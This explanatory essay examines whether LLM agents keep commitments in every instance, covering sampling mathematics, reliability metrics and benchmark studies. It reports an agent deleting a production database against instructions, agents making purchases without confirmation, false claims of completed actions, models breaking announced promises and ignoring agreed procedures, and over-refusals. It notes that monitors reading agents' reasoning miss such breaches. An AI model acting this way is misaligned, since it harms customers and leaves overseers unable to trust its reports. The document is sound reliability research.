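# Making language models keep commitments in every instance rather than on average

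## What a commitment asks of a model that samples its answers

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies use such models as agents, whose text also triggers actions such as looking up an account, issuing a refund or deleting a file. The company that runs an agent writes some commitments into its instructions, and the agent makes others when it tells a customer what it will do.

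AI agents sometimes break commitments. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works through a web browser, made a purchase without its user's confirmation, and how an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Both agents had looked capable in internal assessments. An agent with a good average record can still fail in these ways, partly because of how a model produces its text.

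### Drawing text one token at a time

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in that vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and they can be any real number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. If zₖ is the logit of token k, then

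p(k) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The system draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text until it draws a token that marks the end. This random draw is why ChatGPT can answer the same question differently on different occasions, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical essay from an AI company, explains.

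Suppose an agent handling a refund request is choosing among three tokens: "escalate" with a logit of 9, "deny" with 7 and "approve" with 2. The exponentials are about 8,103, 1,097 and 7.4. Dividing each by their sum gives 88%, 12% and 0.08%, so the agent approves roughly once in 1,250 draws. Further training might lower the logit of "approve" to −10, and the agent would then approve about once in 200 million draws. No finite logit makes the probability zero, because the exponential function is always positive. *On Architectures for Including Visual Information in Neural Language Models* (2019) gives this reason why softmax never assigns a word a probability of zero, and *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) calls the resulting distribution "dense".

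The same holds for a whole text. The probability of an output y, made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, given an input x, is a product:

π(y|x) = p(y₁|x) · p(y₂|x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ|x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

A softmax model gives every token a positive probability at each step, so it also gives every string of tokens a positive probability. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) treats this as a nuisance because some of the probability goes to strings that nobody wants.

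The rule π is the model's policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a mapping from states to actions. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) defines the state as the prompt plus the tokens so far and the action as the next token. A model with fixed weights and fixed decoding settings is one policy, however many customers it serves. An instance is one run of the policy on one input, ending in one output or action. The policy's support is the set of outputs with a probability above zero. Under plain softmax sampling, the support is every token sequence the model could write.

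In practice, rounding can turn an extremely small probability into exactly zero, though nobody chooses where that happens. Many systems also cut off the improbable tail of the distribution before sampling. This shrinks the support, but it removes tokens based only on their probability, so a forbidden token that scores well remains. Greedy decoding removes the most, keeping only the highest-scoring token at every step.

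### A refund limit and a claim to file

A restraint commitment is a commitment never to do something, such as a customer-service agent's promise not to approve any refund above $100 without a manager. A performance commitment is a commitment to do something, such as the agent's promise to file a customer's claim today.

The refund limit and the promise to file fail in different ways. An agent that does nothing keeps the limit but always breaks the promise. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition in which a debtor owes a creditor an action once some condition holds, within a time window, unless something releases the debtor. Here the agent owes the customer the filing by the end of the day, once the customer has supplied the details. Whether the agent can file also depends on things outside the text. If it has no tool for filing claims and no way to get a colleague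 to do it, "I'll file it today" is already empty when the agent writes it. If it has the tool but ends its turn without calling it, the promise may still fail, because many agents do not run again until the customer writes.

It can also be unclear what counts as a breach, as when someone splits a 180-dollar refund into two of 90 dollars, or files the claim on time under the wrong account number. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) say in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions, and evidence. The company should therefore define a breach in advance. We write B(x, y) = 1 if output y breaks the commitment on input x, and B(x, y) = 0 otherwise.

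### Three standards

For a given input x, the violation probability is the chance that one run on x breaks the commitment:

v(x) = Σ π(y|x) · B(x, y), summed over all outputs y

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the same quantity for undesired behavior in general and calls it the elicitation probability. In terms of v(x), "the agent keeps its commitment" can mean at least three things, where ε is a small number that the company picks.

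1. The average standard: E[v(x)] ≤ ε, where x follows the distribution of messages that customers send. Over all that traffic, the rate of violations is at most ε.
2. The per-input standard: v(x) ≤ ε for every input x. No message, however odd, raises the chance of a violation above ε.
3. The support standard: B(x, y) = 0 for every input x and every output y with π(y|x) > 0. Nothing the system can produce breaks the commitment.

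The average and per-input standards both bound a rate, so they are forms of policy-level reliability. The support standard formalizes per-instance reliability. It implies the per-input standard, which implies the average standard for the same ε, but neither converse holds.

An agent can meet the average standard and still fall far short of the per-input standard. Imagine 10,000 equally common messages. On 9,990 of them the agent never breaks the refund limit, and on the other ten it breaks the limit half the time. The average violation rate is 0.05%, which passes at ε = 0.1%, but anyone who sends one of those ten messages has an even chance of an unauthorized refund. The average would be the same if the failures were spread evenly across all the messages, a point that Rabanser and colleagues make about accuracy scores. The average also depends on which messages people send. A customer who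 discovers one of the ten can send it repeatedly, and then the distribution behind the average no longer describes the traffic. Jones and colleagues find that the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so they forecast the maximum over many queries as well as the total.

Training methods often aim at the average. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), a proposal for training a model under a safety constraint, describes its objective as enforcing safety "in expectation (not per-sample)", on the grounds that constraining every possible response would make optimization brittle. Ji and colleagues start from the same kind of constraint, a budget on the expected safety cost, and replace it with one that must hold "almost surely". In mathematics that phrase means with probability one. If the cost budget rules out every violation, this amounts to the support standard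 on the input in question. They also gloss the phrase as a probability approaching one, which is weaker because it could still allow an occasional refund over the limit.

Plain softmax sampling gives a positive probability, on every input, to the string of tokens that approves a 400-dollar refund without a manager. The agent therefore fails the support standard on every input, however good its training was. It also fails that standard for the promise to file, because strings in which it chats and never files anything have positive probability too. Training can make v(x) very small, but reliably making it zero requires changing how the system selects tokens or checking the output before it takes effect.

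### Why determinism does not settle it

Removing randomness from a model's answers does not ensure that it keeps a commitment. A system is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output, but that output can be wrong. A deterministic agent may wrongly approve the same 400-dollar refund every time it receives the same message.

Rabanser and colleagues build this into their measure of consistency. They run the agent several times on each task, compute the share p of successful runs, and score the task as (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. Conversely, an agent can word its refusal differently in every conversation and still never break the refund limit, because B(x, y) is 0 for all those wordings.

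If a model is deterministic, each input has only one possible output, so v(x) is either 0 or 1. For any ε below 1, the per-input standard is then the same as the support standard, and the remaining problem is to find which inputs lead to a violation. That can be an easier problem, since one run is enough to check an input. But determinism doesn't guarantee better behavior. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports tests in which switching off the randomness helped two agents and hurt a third.

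### What repetition does to a small failure rate

Suppose that each run keeps the refund limit with probability 99.9%, and that the runs are independent. The probability that all of 1,000 runs keep it is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

So there is a 63% chance of at least one unauthorized refund. If each run has a small failure probability q, the chance of no failures in n runs is close to e^(−qn), so it depends on the product qn. A company that wants a 99% chance of no failures needs a failure probability per run of about one in 100,000 for 1,000 runs, and about one in 100 million for a million runs.

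Some inputs are more likely than others to lead to a violation, and the formula that Jones and colleagues use allows for this. The chance of at least one violation over n inputs, with one run on each, is 1 − (1 − v(x₁)) · … · (1 − v(xₙ)). They point out that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Tests of that size can miss rare violations. For example, an agent that breaks the refund limit once in 1,000 runs on average has a 37% chance of showing no violations in a 1,000-run test.

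The 37% figure assumes that failures are independent, and Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying reliabilities when agents share a model, because those agents tend to fail together. In an extreme case, a faulty update breaks the refund limit in every run on one day in a thousand and in no run on any other day. The average failure rate is still 0.1%, but 99.9% of days have no violations. Every copy of a model runs the same policy, so a flaw in that policy can affect them all, unlike a lapse by one human clerk. Anthropic makes a related point in its constitution for its Claude models, writing that because Claude talks with so many people, it is in "an unusually repeated game", where single incidents of dishonesty can damage trust in it everywhere.

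### If "ought" implies "can"

Many moral philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can": nobody is obligated to do what they cannot do. *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2026) distinguishes ten versions of this principle. In one of them, "can" means that the agent has an available choice that guarantees the result. Under plain softmax sampling, the refund agent cannot guarantee that it will refuse the 400-dollar refund or that it will file the claim, so it seems to follow that it cannot owe either act. It can still have a policy under which violations are rare. This suggests reading its commitments as statements about that policy, so that "I never approve large refunds without a manager" means that such approvals stay below a stated rate. One bad refund would then not make the statement false. Nor would one unfiled claim show that the agent had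 broken its word, which seems odd when a customer was counting on the agent to file it.

What "ought implies can" requires depends on how strong "can" is. *I Ought, Therefore I Can* (Vranas, 2007) takes it to mean ability plus opportunity, where the ability need not guarantee success, since a chess player may be able to beat an opponent who usually wins. *Non-ideal accessibility* (Lawford-Smith, 2012) proposes that "ought" implies something like "probably succeeding if you try", with a probability above some threshold. This resembles the per-input standard but treats stakes differently. Lawford-Smith lowers the threshold when more is at stake, so that people stay bound to attempt hard and important things, whereas an engineer with more at stake would demand a smaller ε.

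People who doubt their own reliability can also promise less. D'Cruz and Kalef (2015), in *Promising to Try*, argue that a responsible person who sees a significant chance of failing will typically promise only to try. Marušić (2013), in *Promising against the Evidence*, defends promising outright in some of these cases, when the act is up to the person who promises. It isn't obvious whether the refund agent's chance of failing counts as significant, because it is 0.1% if the promise covers one refund and 63% if it covers a thousand.

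## How often models keep their word, and how this is measured

To estimate how likely its agent is to break a commitment, a company has to run the agent many times and check what it did, since nobody can read that probability directly from the model's weights. The company can't tell from the rate alone what to fix, because an agent can break a commitment for at least three different reasons.

Suppose the refund agent approves $400 without escalating to a manager. If it does this once in a thousand runs on the same message, the cause is sampling noise, an unlucky draw of tokens. If it does this in almost every run, it has a systematic tendency. Rerunning the same input many times distinguishes the two. The agent also can't keep its promise to file a claim if it has no filing tool, and comparing its promises with its tools identifies such cases.

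### Counting repeated successes

A benchmark for agents is a set of tasks with a fixed way of grading them. The usual score is pass@1, the average share of runs that succeed. Two other scores describe k independent attempts at one task: pass@k is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds with probability θ, then

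pass@k = 1 − (1 − θ)ᵏ

pass^k = θᵏ

For θ = 0.9 and k = 20, pass@20 is almost exactly 100%, while pass^20 is about 12%. Pass@k is useful to a programmer who can test several candidate programs and keep one that works, but a company whose agent serves 20 customers with the same problem needs pass^k, because each customer gets only one attempt. If success means keeping a commitment on input x, then θ is 1 − v(x), and pass^k is the chance of k runs without a breach.

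In practice θ is unknown, and researchers estimate these scores from a limited number of runs. If c of n runs succeeded, an unbiased estimate of pass^k is

C(c,k) / C(n,k)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. "Unbiased" means that the estimate is right on average over many repetitions of the experiment. The fraction is the share, among all the groups of k runs that one could pick from the n, in which every run succeeded. With 18 successes in 20 runs, for instance, the estimate of pass^5 is 8,568 / 15,504, or 55%. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k and this estimator in 2024 with τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents talk to simulated users, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) recount in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*.

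The pass^k of a whole benchmark is the average of these estimates over its tasks, not the average success rate raised to the power k. Milletarì and Kundu imagine an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of its tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, for an average of 35%. Squaring the average gives 12%, but the true chance of succeeding twice on a randomly chosen task is 0.75 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.64, or 19%, because the successes cluster on the easier tasks. The gap between the two figures shows how unevenly the agent's failures are spread across tasks.

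### Failures that come back on the same tasks

That gap is very large for some current models. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduced Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 office tasks such as refunding part of an order, changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. The agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools that change a mock database. At the end, a program compares the database with the correct final state and rejects wrong, missing or extra changes. Each model attempted every task 20 times, for a total of 10,140 runs per model.

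OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a pass@1 of 58.3% and a pass^20 of 46.9%. If all the tasks had been equally hard and the runs independent, its pass^20 would have been 0.583²⁰, or about 0.002%. The real figure is much higher because Astra passed 231 tasks in all 20 runs and 147 in none. Those 147 tasks account for about 70% of its failed runs.

Most of the 147 tasks that Astra never passed cannot be faulty, because Kimi-K3 passed all but 31 of the 507 tasks at least once. Kimi-K3 therefore solved at least 116 of the 147.

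| Model | pass@1 | Tasks passed in no run | Tasks passed in some runs | Tasks passed in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 106 | 160 | 241 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 147 | 129 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 31 | 408 | 68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 77 | 386 | 44 |

Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same average, but Astra's failures are more concentrated in particular tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) uses a ratio that captures this difference, the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than between runs of the same task. The standard errors that Li and colleagues report imply that this share is about 85% for Astra and a little under half for Kimi-K3. Retrying a failed task would therefore often succeed with Kimi-K3, whose pass@20 is 93.9%, and less often with Astra, whose pass@20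 is 71.0%.

Some of the variation between runs comes from sources other than the agent's token sampling. The simulated customer words its replies differently each time, and a run that crashes because of a server error counts as a failure. Sediqin and colleagues excluded such crashes when they ran five agent configurations on 108 professional tasks, five times each, and sorted the scores into pass, partial and fail. Depending on the configuration, between 18% and 46% of tasks still changed category from one run to another. A single success is therefore weak evidence that the agent will succeed again.

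The same researchers also checked 84 recorded passes, and only 19 met all four criteria: the grader gave the same verdict when they ran it again, the agent had computed its answer in a traceable way, the agent's claim to have finished was true, and the result was stable.

Failures on Thinkingbox are also hard to spot from the conversation. Li and colleagues looked at about 80,000 failed runs by 12 models. In 67%, the agent ended the conversation cleanly after making at least one change to the database, and its last tool call returned no explicit error. A customer or supervisor would probably have taken such a run for a success. In 43% of the failures, the agent made an unwanted change to the database, which is how an agent breaks a restraint commitment. In 25%, a required change was missing, as when an agent never files a claim. The two groups can overlap, and not every unwanted change broke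 an explicit rule.

The grader also does not check what the agent told the customer on 477 of the 507 tasks, so an agent that makes the right refund but describes it wrongly still passes.

### How an estimate of pass^k can flatter a model

Li and colleagues calculated the 46.9% for Astra by raising the observed success rate c/n to the power k, which is called a plug-in estimate. They chose this over the unbiased formula because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than k successes, so with k = 20 it shows little of the difference between weak models.

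Those zeros matter, though, to someone who wants to know whether an agent ever fails. When n and k are both 20, the unbiased estimate is 1 for a task with 20 successes and 0 for every other task, so its average is the share of tasks the agent passed in every run. The plug-in estimate gives a task with 19 successes a credit of 0.95²⁰, or 36%, and a task with 18 successes 12%. GPT-5.2's published pass^20 is 11.75%, but the model passed only 44 of the 507 tasks (8.7%) in every run.

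Averaging over many experiments does not remove this credit, because θ²⁰ is so steep near 1 that lucky results raise the estimate more than unlucky results lower it. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 90%, the true pass^20 is about 12%, but the plug-in estimate from 20 runs averages about 26%.

Few of Astra's tasks fall between perfect records and complete failure, so the choice of formula affects its score less. It has perfect records on 45.6% of the tasks. The published figure for Claude Opus 5, 47.53%, matches 241/507 to the last digit, so that row seems to use the unbiased formula after all. When perfect records are counted for both models, Opus leads Astra by 2.0 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points in the published figures.

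### Promises that nothing could carry out

Thinkingbox measures whether agents do what a customer asks, and its designers made sure each task was possible. Real customers also ask for things an agent has no way to do. Tang and colleagues, whose definition of a commitment appeared earlier, measured how agents respond to such requests.

Researchers wrote or collected 293 requests, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning", and gave them to four open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They tested five setups: no tools, basic tools such as a clock and a calculator, and the basic tools plus one of a scheduler, a memory that lasts between conversations, or a way to pass requests to human staff. A reply failed if it promised something that no tool could deliver, claimed to have done something it hadn't, or made a promise that needed a tool call without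 making the call.

When the four models had no tools and no information about what happens after a reply ends, they failed in 45.9% of their replies. Most of these failures were promises the models could not keep (37.2% of all replies), and the rest were false claims such as "Done! I've set a reminder" (8.7%). OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of replies under the same conditions. It usually declined and explained how else the user could get the result.

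Both numbers warrant caution because GPT-6.1 Sol judged all the replies, including its own, and human annotators checked its judgments only for the open models. They found that it tended to mark replies as failures when they were not. Counting all such disagreements in the models' favor lowers the open models' failure rate to 31.5%, still far above 4.4%. The rate also depends heavily on what people ask for. The open models failed on 82% of requests to remember something for next time, but on only 12% of requests from a collection of customer-support messages.

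Giving the open models a scheduler lowered their failure rate to 14.8%, because it made many of the promises possible to keep. Some models still said "I'll remind you at 9 am" without calling the scheduler. This happened with 7.6% of the promises that needed a call, excluding replies that mainly asked the user for more details. Those promises were feasible, so the cause must be noise or tendency. The experiment cannot distinguish between them because each model answered each request only once per setup.

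Tang and colleagues then tried three fixes. The simplest adds a few facts to the model's instructions, for example that the model runs only when the user sends a message. The second also adds rules, such as never promising a later action without scheduling it. The third runs a checker on each finished reply and has the model rewrite any reply that fails.

An agent could avoid every empty promise by refusing every request, so the researchers also counted over-refusals, where the model declines something its tools would let it do. The table gives the changes in percentage points, averaged over the open models.

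| Fix | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Over-refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Give orders | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

A model with no tools has nothing it could wrongly refuse, so these fixes cannot cause over-refusals in that setup. With a scheduler, the model could serve 193 of the 293 requests, and the over-refusal rate counts only those. Giving the model orders in that setup added about 17 refusals and removed about 13 failures for every 293 requests. Checking and rewriting did much better, although it raised the over-refusal rate by 5.0 points in the setup with a memory. But rewriting only partly fixes a broken performance commitment, because it never adds the missing tool call. It replaces "I'll remind you tomorrow" with a statement that no reminder exists, so the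 agent no longer breaks its word, but the customer still has no reminder.

### Breaking a promise that the agent could keep

In other experiments the agent could easily have kept its word. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, had nine models play six games in which a player often gains by breaking a promise. In one game, each player has five tokens, publicly announces how many it will put into a shared pool, and then privately chooses how many to put in. The pool grows by half, and the players split it equally. With three or more players, each token returns at most half a token to the player who gave it, so each player earns most by giving nothing. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, averaged over the models, the games and groups of three to five players.

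That figure doesn't estimate how often agents break promises to customers. The prompts told the models to maximize their payout. The researchers also wrote the announcements and told each model what it had announced, so that all the models would face the same choices. They argue that models that depart from an assigned announcement would probably depart from their own too. This isn't obvious, because a model that would give nothing could announce zero if it chose its own announcement.

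The experiment is better evidence about the cause of the breaches. The researchers ran each model five times on every scenario and took the most common action as its decision. A breach that occurred in only one of the five runs would not have been counted, so the 56.6% reflects what the models usually did. GPT-5, for example, departed from its announcement in 83% of the token-game scenarios, or about five in six. That is the rate one would expect if it gave nothing whichever of the six possible amounts it had announced.

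Some decisions were less consistent across runs. All five runs agreed in 92.7% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but in only 22.2% for the smaller Qwen3-30B. Still, these breaches remained after a vote, so voting cannot fix them.

Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 grade the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. For most models, the reasoning showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise in the majority of cases. A monitor that searches an agent's reasoning for mentions of lying would miss these cases.

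Models can also consistently break their word when no payout is at stake. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, studied instructions about how to do a job, such as opening each of 50 files individually instead of reading them all in one batch. In the plainest version of the test, none of the six models followed the procedure in any of the 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten of its sessions and then ignored it every time. Shin also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens. All 45 of those sessions failed, including the ones at zero temperature, so randomness was clearly not the cause.

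It is less clear how firmly these models had committed themselves, because the sample wording for the plainest version is just "check these files". When the prompt said "do NOT batch read", four of the six models complied in 90% to 100% of sessions, but GPT-4o stayed at 0% and Llama 3.3 70B reached only 10%. Removing the batch tool raised average compliance from 0% to 75%. The models are also older, so the 0% is better evidence of how stable a bad habit can be than of how today's agents behave.

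Shin shows that a training reward based only on a model's text cannot distinguish an agent that follows a procedure from one that merely says it does. Shin also presents a theorem that such training inevitably produces a gap between what models say and what they do. But the argument leaves both kinds of agent possible, and the same six models complied 97% of the time on a task that required a written reason for each decision. Shin's point about measurement is more convincing. Nine people judged from the agents' text alone whether the agents had followed the procedure, and their majority vote identified none of the 15 sessions in which the agent had. Measuring whether agents keep their commitments therefore requires a log of their actions.

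*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports much smaller gaps in a setting closer to office work. The researchers gave three open-weight models the role of a corporate assistant for which "rules are non-negotiable", along with memories of having resisted pressure. They first asked the assistant how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. Then they gave it one of 96 multiple-choice compliance decisions from 12 regulated fields and pushed back on its answer.

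Every model professed a strong or absolute commitment to the rules in every run. After the pushback, Gemma4-31B still chose a forbidden option in 2.9% of runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 5.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash in 6.2%. Since every run began with such a commitment, it did not help predict which runs would end in a violation. The figures pool all the scenarios, so they do not show whether the models broke the rules every time on a few decisions or occasionally on many.

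### What a clean record proves

Suppose a company tests its refund agent in n independent runs and finds no breach. If the true violation rate is q, the chance of this result is, as before, about e^(−qn), which falls to 5% when qn is ln 20, or about 3. A rate above 3/n would therefore have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one breach. So after n clean runs, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

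To show that the agent breaks its refund limit at most once in a million runs, the company needs about three million clean runs. A million clean runs would only support a bound of three in a million. If one breach occurs in n runs, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the company needs 4.7 million runs in total. The agent must also be considerably better than the standard to be likely to pass. An agent with a true breach rate of one in a million has only a 5% chance of completing three million runs without a breach. For a 95% chance, its true rate has to be about one in 58 million.

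Twenty runs is very few compared with numbers like these. When Astra passes a task 20 times out of 20, its failure rate on that task could still be as high as 14%. Pooling its 231 perfect tasks into 4,620 clean runs would be misleading, because those tasks were selected for having no failures.

The rule of three also assumes that the test runs are independent draws from the same traffic that the agent will meet in service. Running a few messages over and over does not satisfy this. In the analysis by Milletarì and Kundu, the variance of an average success rate over M tasks, with N runs on each, is

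(τ² + s²/N) / M

where τ² is the variance of the true success probabilities between tasks and s² is the average variance between single runs of the same task. More runs per task shrink only the second term. If the company spreads three million clean runs over 300 randomly chosen messages, it learns a great deal about those 300. As a sample of everything that customers might write, however, it has only 300 observations, and these cannot rule out that 1% of messages cause a breach every time.

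Even a huge and varied test covers only messages like the ones in it. To show that an agent meets the per-input standard at a failure rate of one in a million, the company would need three million failure-free runs on every possible message. A deterministic agent would need only one run per message, which is one practical reason to remove randomness from decoding.

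## Greedy decoding: always taking the most probable token

Greedy decoding is the simplest way to remove randomness from a model's answers. It always takes the token with the highest logit, so on any one input the agent either always breaks the refund limit or never does.

### From temperature to greedy decoding

Software for running language models usually has a setting called the temperature, T, which divides every logit before the softmax:

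p(k) = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature of 1 gives plain softmax. Lower temperatures widen the gaps between logits, which makes the most probable tokens even more likely. In the earlier example with logits of 9, 7 and 2, the refund agent approves about once in 1,250 draws at T = 1, once in 46 at T = 2 and once in 1.2 million at T = 0.5.

Let z₁ be the highest logit. Any other token k is less probable than the top token by a factor of

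exp(−(z₁ − zₖ)/T)

As T approaches zero, the exponent goes to minus infinity and this factor goes to zero, so the top token ends up with all the probability. Greedy decoding is this limit. Software cannot divide by zero, so it treats a temperature of zero as an instruction to take the top token. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, write the rule for step t as

yₜ = argmax p(w|x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

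where argmax picks the token w with the highest probability.

Two other common settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k highest-scoring tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p. The system then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. With k = 2 or p = 0.95, the refund agent keeps "escalate" and "deny" and can no longer approve. Its answer still varies between those two, and a customer who pushes "approve" into second place can make approval possible again.

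Taking the most probable token at each step does not always give the most probable complete answer. Suppose the agent's answer starts with "I" with probability 0.6 or "Approved" with probability 0.4. "Approved" is a complete answer, while "I" leads to ten wordings of a refusal, each with a probability of about 0.06. The most probable single answer is "Approved", but greedy decoding starts with "I" and produces a refusal.

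Now suppose that half of the refusals start with "Sorry" and half with "Unfortunately". Each word has a probability of 0.3, so greedy decoding picks "Approved", even though 60% of sampled answers would be refusals. The model is equally likely to refuse in both cases, so whether greedy decoding keeps the refund limit can depend on which words the refusals start with.

### The refund request in two contexts

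For simplicity, suppose that the agent's decision on a 400-dollar refund comes down to one token, "refuse" or "approve". When a customer makes an ordinary request, "refuse" has a probability of 0.997. The agent breaks the limit in three of every 1,000 such requests on average with sampling, and never with greedy decoding.

Another customer writes that a manager has already agreed by phone and that the money is for an urgent medical bill. This lowers the probability of "refuse" to 0.48. Sampling now breaks the limit about half the time, and greedy decoding breaks it every time.

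| Temperature | Breaches, ordinary request | Breaches, persuasive request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 0.0009% | 54% |
| 0.1 | less than one in 10²⁵ | 69% |
| 0 (greedy) | none | 100% |

Whether greedy decoding lowers the average breach rate depends on how common persuasive requests are. If they make up one request in 1,000 and the rest are ordinary, sampling at T = 1 breaks the limit in 0.35% of runs and greedy decoding in 0.1%. If more than about one request in 160 is persuasive, greedy decoding has the higher average breach rate.

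Customers may also try again. Someone who sends the ordinary request in 1,000 separate conversations has a 95% chance of at least one approval under sampling, but no chance under greedy decoding. The persuasive request works on the first try under greedy decoding and has a 97% chance of working at least once in five tries under sampling, so randomness gives the company little protection against a persistent customer. Sampling protects the company more when many customers each try the persuasive request once, because it turns away about half of them.

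### Other wordings of the same request

Greedy decoding fixes the output only for an exact prompt. The prompt includes the company's instructions and the whole conversation so far, so two customers with the same problem rarely give the agent the same input. Any change to the text, such as a reworded request or an added sentence, can shift the logits. If the two most probable tokens are close, the shift can swap their order, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different token. Rounding differences in a server's arithmetic can also swap them, even when the prompt has not changed.

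Very small changes to a prompt can change a model's answer. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes an earlier experiment on 11 classification tasks in which extra whitespace or a polite phrase changed models' predictions. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews older measurements, including a 2024 finding that accuracy could differ by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. Larger models were not always more consistent across prompts. In one comparison of Llama 2 chat models, the spread of scores across prompts was slightly larger for the 70-billion-parameter model than for the 7-billion one, even though its average score was higher.

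Newer models are still sensitive to wording. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that typos and spacing changes consistently lowered accuracy, by several points even for the largest models tested. The changes also affected commercial models, and GPT-5 with minimal thinking had the largest absolute declines despite its high accuracy on the original prompts. *AlienBench* (2026) tested six wordings of a creative prompt that differed in details such as "imagine" or "picture" and "creature" or "organism". Mistral Large 4's average novelty score ranged from 5.16 to 7.97 depending on the wording. Inventing a creature leaves a model far more freedom than deciding on a refund, so this result is weaker evidence about commitments.

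*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no such effect in an experiment on decisions. Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded 285 questions about whether to attend first to a living being or to an object. Two other models checked that the meaning was unchanged, which left 262 pairs of original and reworded questions. The rewording caused no statistically reliable shift in how often the four tested models put the living being first.

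This is good evidence that a rate can stay stable after rewording, but weaker evidence about single cases. If rewording makes an agent break the refund limit on ten requests where it used to keep it, and keep it on ten where it used to break it, the breach rate stays the same but 20 customers get a different decision. The accuracy drops in *Brittlebench* may also understate how many answers changed, because answers that improved cancel out some that got worse.

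Wordings that will cause trouble are also hard to spot in advance. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined 50 prompts that ask models to grade other models' answers. Six features of the wording, including length, sentence structure and choice of verb, predicted agreement between the grading models no better than a random grouping of the prompts. If the same is true of refund requests, a company cannot identify the risky ones by their style and has to test many wordings.

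### Repetition in reasoning models

Greedy decoding can also trap a model in a loop. Once the text starts repeating, the most probable next token is often one that continues the repetition. If a token that would break the loop has a 10% chance on each pass, sampling escapes after about ten passes on average. Greedy decoding takes that token only if it becomes the most probable one. A 2020 study by Holtzman and others, cited by Joshi and colleagues, found that greedy decoding often produces repetitive text and proposed top-p sampling as a remedy.

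The problem matters more for reasoning models, which write many intermediate steps before answering and so have more chances to start looping. In 2025 the developers of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, two open-weight reasoning models, warned users about endless repetition and recommended a temperature of about 0.6. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* recommends keeping the default temperature of 1.0 because lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematical and reasoning tasks.

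A refund agent stuck in a loop stays within its refund limit but never files the claim. Greedy decoding can therefore make a restraint commitment safer on most inputs but a performance commitment less reliable.

### Who can still set the temperature

Many companies can no longer choose greedy decoding because the developers of leading commercial models have removed the controls it needs. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value returns an error on Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and can return one on Haiku 5.5. In August, Anthropic also removed the three settings from the main functions of its Python software. A November note on watermarking implies that the older Sonnet 4.6 still accepts them.

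OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove temperature and top-p from a request unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that option, but GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do. A company that wants greedy decoding from one of those three has to give up reasoning that might have led to a better decision. OpenAI's earlier reasoning models generally took no sampling settings either, according to a table that a user compiled in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's forum.

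Tang and colleagues ran into this limit in their study of empty promises. They ran the four open-weight models at a temperature of 0.7, but could run GPT-6.1 Sol only at its default. They also couldn't set its temperature to 0 when they used it to judge the replies. Its judgments were identical on repeated calls, but the researchers caution that this isn't guaranteed.

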